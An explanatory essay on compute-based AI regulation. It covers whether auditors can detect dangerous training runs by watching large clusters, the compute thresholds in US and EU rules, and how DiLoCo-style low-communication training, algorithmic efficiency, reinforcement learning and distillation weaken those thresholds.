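Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use finished models, as they do with most products, but think such rules are not enough. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, so a copy is hard to find. If a developer publishes the weights or thieves steal them, copies spread beyond anyone's control. A model could also do serious harm inside the company that built it, before any release. Governments already control the ingredients of some dangerous technologies for similar reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, covers chemicals that people could use to make weapons.

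The main benefit of watching clusters is early notice. A developer has to order chips, find a site and secure electricity long before training starts, and the run then takes months. So an auditor who learns of a cluster when its owner orders the chips has plenty of time to ask questions before the model exists.

The auditor would also know roughly how many developers could train a model of a given size. Sastry and colleagues put the number of organisations working at the frontier in the tens, few enough for a regulator to know each one. A large cluster also has a fixed location, so inspectors can visit it, examine the hardware and compare its electricity use with what the owner reports. In an emergency, a government with the legal power could order the owner to switch it off.

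### The argument step by step

In its strongest form, the argument has six premises. The brackets name the sections that test them.

1. Only models trained with a great deal of compute are dangerous. (*The case that training compute says too little about capability*)
2. Most of the computing that makes a model dangerous goes into one training run, rather than into the company's experiments and other work. (*The case for accounting for all of a company's compute*)
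3. A run that large takes thousands of accelerators working for months. (The calculations in the first section support this for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and above.)
4. Those accelerators have to be in one cluster, because slow links would make the run too slow or expensive. (*The case that training can be spread over slow links* and *How large spread-out training could become*)
5. Outsiders can find every cluster of that size. (*What can be seen from outside*)
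6. An auditor can tell whether a cluster is training a large model, perhaps with help from records that the chips themselves keep, as Shavit proposed in 2023. (*Whether an auditor can tell what a cluster is doing*)
7. So an auditor who watches large clusters sees every dangerous training run.

The argument's weak point is the word "every", because a single exception to any premise could let a dangerous run go undetected. Sastry and colleagues make a weaker claim. They warn that some narrow models, such as ones for military use, could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and say that clusters would become harder to detect if training could be spread over many data centres.

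A weaker conclusion is easier to defend, namely that an auditor who watches large clusters would see most large runs by companies that aren't trying to hide them. Premises 4 and 5 matter much less here, because a cooperative company can say where its chips are, even if they are at several sites. Premise 6 still matters somewhat, since the auditor may want to check the company's account. Such monitoring would probably cover most of today's leading developers, but it would offer little protection against a developer determined to train in secret.

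### How rules have used computing power

President Biden built several of these premises into Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's archive of official documents, companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster above a separate size threshold had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

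The order defined a large cluster by three conditions:

- the machines were all in a single data centre;
- they were connected, directly or through one another, by networking of over 100 gigabits per second;
- they had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

The first two conditions correspond to premise 4. Another provision, which relied on that premise even more directly, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department adopted its own definition, a model counted if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it on a cluster of this kind. A model trained across two sites would arguably not have counted, however large it was.

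The cluster threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s was high. Reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 in 8-bit arithmetic. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order didn't specify which to use. Either way, the 29,000 H100s needed for a hundred-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have fallen well short, so their owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

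Most AI clusters would easily have met the network condition, but a developer could have deliberately stayed just below 100 gigabits per second. If the limit applied to each chip, training in the previous section's data-parallel example would not have slowed down, because it needs only 17 gigabits per second per chip. Training a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, which needs about 310, would have taken about three times as long. A limit on network speed therefore describes reasonably well how developers normally build clusters, but it would do little to stop someone trying to avoid the rule.

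President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, used the order's figures of 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second, but it never became law.

The thresholds in the main laws now in force or about to take effect are based on training compute and don't mention network speed. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

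California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a threshold ten times as high, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's will follow in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The California and New York laws place duties only on developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered companies that provide computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

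Scher and colleagues (2025) go much further than any of these laws, proposing an international agreement that would require owners to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The table below converts the thresholds into chips and power, using the figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight-H100 server cited by Sastry and colleagues. The power estimates leave out cooling and networking.

| Threshold | Where it appears | H100s | Power |
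|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 16 H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues' proposal | 16 | 20 kilowatts |
| Model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 2,900 for a hundred days | 4 megawatts |
| Model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York, Illinois | 29,000 for a hundred days | 37 megawatts |
| Cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 100,000, in 16-bit arithmetic | 128 megawatts |

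The argument that large clusters can be detected works best for the bottom two rows. A site drawing 4 megawatts is no bigger than many ordinary data centres, and 16 H100s fit in two servers. An agreement with a limit that low would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because nobody could find such small clusters by their buildings or electricity use.

Congress had not passed any of the federal bills by early December 2026. Their tests vary:

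- The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, used the 10²⁶ threshold in its July text and applied to developers as soon as they began training. Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised version in November, but the new text had not appeared a week later.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would also use 10²⁶ and would make developers submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
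- The AI Kill Switch Act would use money instead, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices, and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, and it will buy more as computing gets cheaper.
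- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by what it can do, without a fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December 2026, would let a government body require companies to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", as Hashim and colleagues report. Computing power is an obvious candidate for such a limit.

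### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make a more modest case for compute thresholds. They call training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and argue that regulators should use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. A model above the threshold would trigger a notification, evaluations and a risk assessment. The results, rather than the amount of compute, would generally determine which safeguards the developer needs.

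They prefer compute for this first step mainly because of timing. Before a run starts, a developer can estimate its training compute from the planned number of parameters and tokens. Regulators can't test what a model can do until it is at least partly trained, and they can't count its users until it is released. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check a developer's figure without learning how the model works. Compute roughly tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

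It is also hard to cheat by using less compute. With the same methods, a model trained with less compute will generally be less capable and therefore less dangerous, so a developer who stays under the threshold has partly done what the regulator wanted. This argument weakens over time as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

A filter can still be useful despite mistakes that would ruin the stronger argument. If it catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra testing. If it misses a specialised but dangerous model, other laws may still apply. Compute has to correlate with risk, but the filter can work even if some dangerous models are small and some large runs are spread across several clusters. However, it depends heavily on developers reporting honestly. Cloud companies' records help check reports about rented chips, but a company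 that owns its chips can keep its own records.

Even a simple filter requires deciding which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. When they wrote, later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. But they also cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A note in the preamble to the EU AI Act suggests counting these later stages, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act explicitly counted them. Counting them looks more sensible now that developers spend much more on reinforcement learning.

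Another problem is that a fixed threshold catches more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, ranging from 61 to 528 across its slower and faster scenarios. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) made a broadly similar forecast of 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts count only publicly known models that meet certain criteria, so they miss any that companies keep secret.

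Regulators could respond by raising the threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have required them to consider this at least every two years, but it didn't let them lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the threshold should rise if tests show that models just above it are safe, but that it may need to fall if better methods make smaller runs dangerous.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would include about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, according to their median forecast. This would keep a regulator's workload steady. But a model that was just as dangerous as before could drop out of scope because someone else had trained a bigger one.

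## The case that training can be spread over slow links

The case for monitoring depends on large runs needing all their accelerators in one cluster. Several research groups are trying to remove this need through low-communication training, in which copies of a model synchronise rarely or send compressed updates. Google DeepMind wants to train one model across distant data centres, partly to use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Covenant AI, want many hardware owners to train models together over the internet, so that people without a huge cluster can take part. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues argue in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) that developers still synchronise at every step largely because that approach suits existing hardware and has been tuned for years.

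Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes three ways to spread training over slow links: data parallelism, model parallelism and reinforcement learning. Most of the published results are on data parallelism.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a technique for training a model on many people's devices without collecting their data in one place. Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, and training proceeds in rounds:

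1. All the groups start from the same weights.
2. Each group trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimiser (the inner optimiser). Chips inside a group synchronise at every step over fast links, but the groups exchange nothing with each other.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference records how far, and in what direction, the H steps moved that copy.
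4. The groups average their differences.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the starting weights. Every group adopts the result and begins the next round.

In its simplest form, step 5 is:

new weights = starting weights − α × average difference

With α = 1, this just averages the copies, which Douillard and colleagues found performed poorly. DiLoCo's outer optimiser instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running record of recent averages and moves further in directions that persist from round to round.

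The difference contains one value per parameter, just like a gradient, so each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism. But the copies exchange it only once every H steps, which cuts average traffic by a factor of H. In the Llama 3 example from earlier, each chip needed about 17 gigabits per second and each copy of the model spanned 128 chips, so one copy had to send about 2.2 terabits per second. With H = 500, the average falls to about 4.4 gigabits per second, a small fraction of what a modern fibre can carry on one colour of light. Each step would take about 6 seconds, so the copies would synchronise roughly every 50 minutes.

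That average is misleading because the original DiLoCo stops training during the exchange. On a link of 4.4 gigabits per second, the chips would compute for 50 minutes and then wait for another 50. A much faster link is needed to keep the chips computing most of the time. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To spend 95% of the time computing, ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second between sites, and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 34. Synchronising a hundred times less often therefore reduced the required speed only about tenfold.

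### What DiLoCo costs in quality

In their main 2023 experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained eight copies of a small model with 150 million parameters, synchronising them every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Their method, DiLoCo, reached 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as much.

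This comparison probably favored DiLoCo. The ordinary run used a batch of about 4 million tokens, as large as GPT-3's, which is probably wasteful for such a small model. When the researchers kept the batch small and took eight times as many steps, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 14.72, though it took eight times as long.

Charles and colleagues made a fairer comparison by searching for the best learning rate and batch size for each method at seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with H = 30. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller models. The table shows how much DiLoCo's loss (its prediction error on new text) differed from that of ordinary training.

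| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the study's fitted curve for ordinary training, loss is inversely proportional to N^0.095, where N is the number of parameters. Data also grew in proportion to N, so compute grew in proportion to N². On that curve, a developer using eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model would need roughly a quarter more compute to make up for the 1.1% higher loss. With four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model, the developer would need about 6% more.

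The penalty clearly shrinks as models grow from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, but the trend beyond that is less clear. The fitted curves for ordinary training and for DiLoCo with four copies cross at about 4 billion parameters, so DiLoCo should have been ahead at 10 billion. In practice it was still slightly behind, and by more than at 4 billion. Imperfect settings could explain this, since the researchers didn't tune the two largest models directly.

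### Why the copies drift apart

In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of the model calculates its next gradient from the same weights, but in DiLoCo the copies have the same weights only at the start of a round. After the first step, each copy calculates its gradients from its own slightly different weights, and the differences grow with every step. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, the longer the copies train alone, the less the average of their weight changes resembles the update that tightly synchronised training would have made. In the original experiments, raising H, the number of steps in a round, from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9%.

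Adding copies while keeping the total batch the same size also makes each copy's path noisier, because each copy gets fewer tokens per step. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that the copies' differences from the shared model are almost perpendicular to one another. The average of M perpendicular moves of length R has length R/√M, so with 8 copies the shared model moves only about 35% as far as each copy did, and with 16 copies, about 25%.

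A developer can compensate by making the outer optimiser take larger steps. Google's team averaged the lengths and directions of the moves separately, which makes the combined move as long as the average individual one. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. The method can't remove all the noise in the combined move's direction.

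Researchers are less sure why the harm is smaller for larger models. Douillard and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the weights of larger models interfere less when averaged, as earlier work on combining separately trained networks had found. Batch size may also help. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size rises with model size, so each copy of a large model can have a big enough share of the batch to estimate well which way to adjust its weights.

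### Streaming and compression

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, removes most of the waiting. Its developers made three changes:

- The groups send the model in parts. In a model with 24 layers, they exchange three layers at a time, on a rotating schedule. Each layer still synchronises once every H steps, but the largest single transfer is an eighth of the size.
- Training continues while a part is in transit. When the averaged version arrives a few steps later, each group blends it with its own current version. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.
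- The groups send each value as a 4-bit number. This did no measurable harm.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues tested the combination on a model with 1 billion parameters, using two copies and H = 100. After 250 billion tokens, it had the same loss as ordinary training (2.45) and had exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. They estimate that the run would take 8.75 hours on a 1-gigabit link, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training and 6.75 hours with infinitely fast links. But two copies is the easiest case, as the table above shows.

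In the Llama 3 example, the 4.4-gigabit-per-second link would be fast enough without pausing training if data were sent during computation. Sending 4-bit values would cut the required speed to about 1.1 gigabits per second for 128 H100s.

Compressing further is harder. When Google's team sent 2-bit values in a later test, the loss rose by 32%. Dropping the smaller values also made the Streaming DiLoCo models noticeably worse. The usual remedy is error feedback, in which each group remembers whatever it left out and adds it to the next update. SparseLoCo, a method that *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes, works this way. In each round, a group does the following:

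1. It adds 95% of its stored remainder to the new difference.
2. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block, as 2-bit numbers.
3. It stores everything it didn't send, including the rounding errors, as the new remainder.

Suppose a weight's difference is 1 unit in every round, and each group sends only values above 5. Without error feedback, the other groups would never receive the change. With error feedback, the stored amount grows from 1 to 1.95, then 2.85, and passes 5 in the sixth round. Small but consistent changes therefore still reach the other groups, though with a delay.

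Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block. Sending 64 values from a block of 4,096 therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block as ordinary 32-bit values would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. This reduction multiplies the saving from synchronising less often.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, the groups still have to keep pace with one another, so a breakdown in one can stop them all. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, lets each group train at its own speed. A central program running on ordinary CPUs holds the shared model and updates one twenty-fourth of it at each step. It collects that part from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time, and sends back the result. Groups that have processed more tokens count for more in the average. After a long time offline, a group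 copies the current weights from another group and resumes training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement, gives two comparisons with ordinary training, both from simulations. In the first, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 gigabits per second between eight sites, while ordinary training needs 198. According to the technical report, these figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps, with chips computing 95% of the time. The lower figure also assumes 4-bit values. With 16-bit values, it would be 3.3 gigabits per second.

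A much larger model would need more bandwidth, but the increase would be less than proportional to its size because its steps take longer. In the simulations, doubling the length of a step halves the required bandwidth. If the required bandwidth also rises in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters and 20-second steps would need about 6 gigabits per second.

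In the second comparison, Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the chips did useful work 88% of the time. Ordinary training managed 27% when it stopped completely at each failure, and 58% when it continued with fewer chips.

Google also trained a real model, with 12 billion parameters, using eight groups spread across four US regions and connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the groups in one place, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links, according to the announcement. The technical report calls the latter a "somewhat contrived comparison" because the team had not tried to reserve extra bandwidth, as a company would for a large run.

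Model quality held up well. At 9 billion parameters, the Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens also performed about as well as its ordinarily trained equivalent, but that run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. But in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tried a version of DiLoCo on nanochat, a small open-source project for training chatbots, and their model was worse after pretraining than an ordinary one, according to Google's report.

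*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a later variant, loosens synchronisation further by letting the copies of the model differ even after an exchange, as long as the differences stay small. This reduces waiting and makes training less sensitive to failed connections. Its results are comparable to DiLoCo's, and in some cases nearly identical.

The most important effect for monitoring is that companies with several data centres could split a run among them. A hundred-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s at a single site. If the chips were divided into eight groups, each at its own site, each group would need about 3,600, or 4,500 if training eight copies takes a quarter more compute. Each site would draw only about 5 or 6 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. The groups could also use different chips. Google trained one model on two generations of TPU whose speeds differed by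 18%, with no loss of quality. In another test, it added up to three times as many chips for part of a run, to imitate computers that are free only at night, and finished the same total computing in 62% of the time.

### Training over the internet

In 2024, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was one of the first large tests of DiLoCo on ordinary internet connections. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, when its developers called it the largest run of this kind. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes both runs. The table's training compute figures come from the 6ND formula. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

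| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Groups taking part at once | up to 14, with 8 H100s each | up to 20, mostly with 8 B200s each |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Exchange time per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
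| Share of time spent computing | 82% | 94.5% |
| MMLU score | 32.7% | 67.1% |

INTELLECT-1 sent its updates as 8-bit numbers, while Covenant-72B compressed its updates further with SparseLoCo. This let Covenant-72B synchronise more often than INTELLECT-1 and still spend less time doing it, even though the model is seven times as large.

The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the link speeds Lidin and colleagues report, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading one would take over two minutes and downloading the other 19 updates would take ten minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the limits applied to each GPU instead of each group of eight. But even if every exchange took 12 minutes, the chips would spend about 60% of their time computing.

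The chips were also less productive while they computed. Each group processed about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per B200. That is less than 25% of the chip's peak, compared with 38–43% in Llama 3's training. This may be partly because eight GPUs have barely enough memory to train a model of this size. The fixed 20-minute window, which gave slower groups time to finish, may also have left faster ones idle.

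Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model trained on almost twice as many tokens. It did slightly better on MMLU (67.1% against 65.6%) and worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). However, Covenant AI had newer and better-filtered data, which could have made up for any loss from the training method. The proper comparison would be an ordinary run on the same data, which Lidin and colleagues report only at small scale. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks dated in 2026.

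Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run without permission, and at least 70 participants did. A checking program tested whether each update improved the model's predictions, chose which updates to include, and rewarded contributors through a blockchain called Bittensor. An auditor looking for large clusters would probably have missed the run, since a single server was enough to take part. But the run's compute was far below any of the legal thresholds. It used about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and about a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

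BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an article on a crypto company's blog, reported in April that the organisers were planning a larger model, with a trillion parameters, on the same part of the Bittensor network. How far such runs could grow depends mainly on how many chips people contribute and how fast their connections are.

### Models too large for one site

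DiLoCo and its successors need a complete copy of the model in every group of accelerators. Covenant-72B fit on eight B200s, but a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs dozens of H200s with fast links between them. Low-communication training therefore splits a large cluster into smaller ones, and the model's memory requirement determines their minimum size.

To use smaller sites than that, developers can put different layers of each copy at different sites. SWARM, a method from 2023, does this with unreliable machines. Several machines hold the same layers, and each sends its results to whichever machine at the next stage is free. If one fails, the others route the work around it. If one stage becomes a bottleneck, machines from other stages can take over some of its layers.

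This kind of splitting needs less communication relative to computation as models grow. Doubling the width of a layer quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles the data passed to the next stage, so the required link speed per chip halves. "SWARM Parallelism" calls this the square-cube law of distributed training, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations on n² numbers.

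This still needs much more bandwidth than DiLoCo, because data for every token must cross between sites in both the forward and backward passes. Suppose three sites with 128 H100s each divide a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The middle site would hold 42 layers and process about 63,000 tokens per second. For each token, it would send 16,384 two-byte numbers in each direction, or about 33 gigabits per second in total. That is more than seven times what the same number of chips needs with DiLoCo at H = 500. A developer can't reduce it by synchronising less often, although compression would help. Distance matters less than it does for tensor parallelism, because the sites can work on other pieces of the batch while data is in transit, but longer distances make the pipeline slower to fill.

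### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts is often most of the work. It took between about half and 87% of the time in the projects described earlier. The groups of chips that generate attempts don't exchange data with one another; they only receive new weights occasionally and send back scored attempts.

The chips that generate attempts send back little data. A batch of 40 million tokens, with 8 bytes for each token and its probability, is about 320 megabytes, which takes less than 3 seconds to send on a 1-gigabit line. The weights these chips receive are much larger. A new copy of a model with 405 billion parameters is 810 gigabytes and takes about 11 minutes to arrive on a 10-gigabit line, but the chips can keep working with the old weights in the meantime. If the model is updated every few minutes, their attempts will come from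 a version that is a few updates old. Asynchronous reinforcement learning can use these older attempts, although they become less useful for training as the model that produced them falls further behind.

Generating also needs much less memory than training, because the chips don't have to store gradients or the optimiser's records. Six H200s can hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so a single eight-GPU server is enough for a generating site. The updating pool still needs fast links, but if generating takes 80% of the computing, only the other 20% has to be in a cluster.

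Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way in 2025. Contributors in different countries generated the attempts, and a central group of chips updated the weights. Although the company is one of the main supporters of training over slow links, it trained the larger INTELLECT-3, released later that year, on 512 H200s joined by fast links in a single cluster.

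## The case that training compute says too little about capability

Watching large clusters helps only if dangerous models take a lot of computing to train. Some critics doubt this, and think even a perfect count of the operations in a training run would be a poor guide to what the model can do. Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known early version of this case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed compute thresholds would probably fail.

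Part of her evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. Falcon-180B came out in September 2023, and seven months later Meta released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that beat it on several tests. The Llama model had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but by the 6ND formula it took about a fifth as much compute, because it was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on only 3.5 trillion.

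In 2025 Epoch AI, writing with the policy newsletter of Google DeepMind, described three problems with rules based on compute:

- An operation spent on one kind of training can add far more capability than an operation spent on another.
- Developers also use compute in ways that the usual count leaves out, such as training a second model to teach the first.
- What a model can do in practice depends partly on the tools and computing power available when people use it.

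When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and a bigger pretraining run reliably produced a better model. Pretraining methods have since improved, and Epoch AI says regulators could handle that change alone by updating their thresholds from time to time. But the other training stages have also grown, and no one has a good understanding of how much each contributes to capability.

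### Better algorithms and stale thresholds

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, for example by filtering the data better or improving the optimiser. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the figure at about sixfold.

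If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves g-fold a year, then after t years it takes:

C₀ ÷ gᵗ

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it halves about every four and a half months and falls tenfold in about 15 months. The tenfold drop takes 25 months if the rate is threefold a year. The table applies both rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and shows how many H100s would supply the required compute in a hundred days.

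| Years from now | Compute at threefold a year | H100s | Compute at sixfold a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

In the bottom right corner, the whole run fits in 17 servers that draw about 170 kilowatts.

A fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated in two ways. Each year more models exceed it, as the forecasts described earlier show, and the models just below it become more capable. The American state laws use the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that President Biden used in October 2023. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year since then, a developer could now match the capability that required 10²⁶ FLOP at the time with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If it had improved threefold a year, the developer would need about 3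 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

These rates are averages, and some developers fall far short of them. Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet in 2026, used a little over half as much compute as Llama 2 70B, an equally capable model from 2023. If the compute needed had fallen threefold each year, it would have used only a little over a twentieth as much. Slow links and heavy compression may explain part of the gap, but leading companies' secrecy about their best methods is another likely reason. A developer who wants to train a dangerous model with little compute needs those methods as well as the chips.

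### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI compares it with GPT-4o, its probable starting point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have barely changed the scores. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer on each question rather than from the extra training.

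DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example because its developers tracked one model throughout its training. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Adding the compute from the two stages together therefore hides most of the improvement, because a regulator who saw the total rise by a tenth or a fifth would expect only a slightly better model. Reinforcement learning may yield less per unit of compute as developers do more of it, since the easiest gains presumably come first. In 2025 the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At that pace, it would have grown from 10% of pretraining compute to match it in four to seven months. The growth must have slowed since, because no company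 can multiply its chips so quickly.

Progress sped up once developers adopted these methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and attributes it to reasoning models.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, as well as to predict the token that actually came next. After "The capital of Australia is", the text gives only the next word, "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not, so the student learns more from each example.

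Epoch AI's main figure for how much compute distillation saves comes from DistilBERT, a 2019 language model. It kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. No comparable figure exists for the leading models of 2026, but distillation is common. Meta, for example, distilled the small and medium versions of Llama 4 from a larger model called Behemoth.

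Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 400 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion:

- training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP;
- running the teacher over the student's data, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 8 × 10²⁴;
- training the teacher took 4.8 × 10²⁵.

A rule that counts only the student's own training run captures about 3% of the total compute and puts the student well below the EU's threshold. The teacher is far above that threshold, so an auditor should at least know that a stronger model exists. Knowing this is less helpful if the student belongs to someone other than the teacher's owner. Outsiders rarely get a teacher's full probabilities, but anyone can pay for its written answers and train a student on them.

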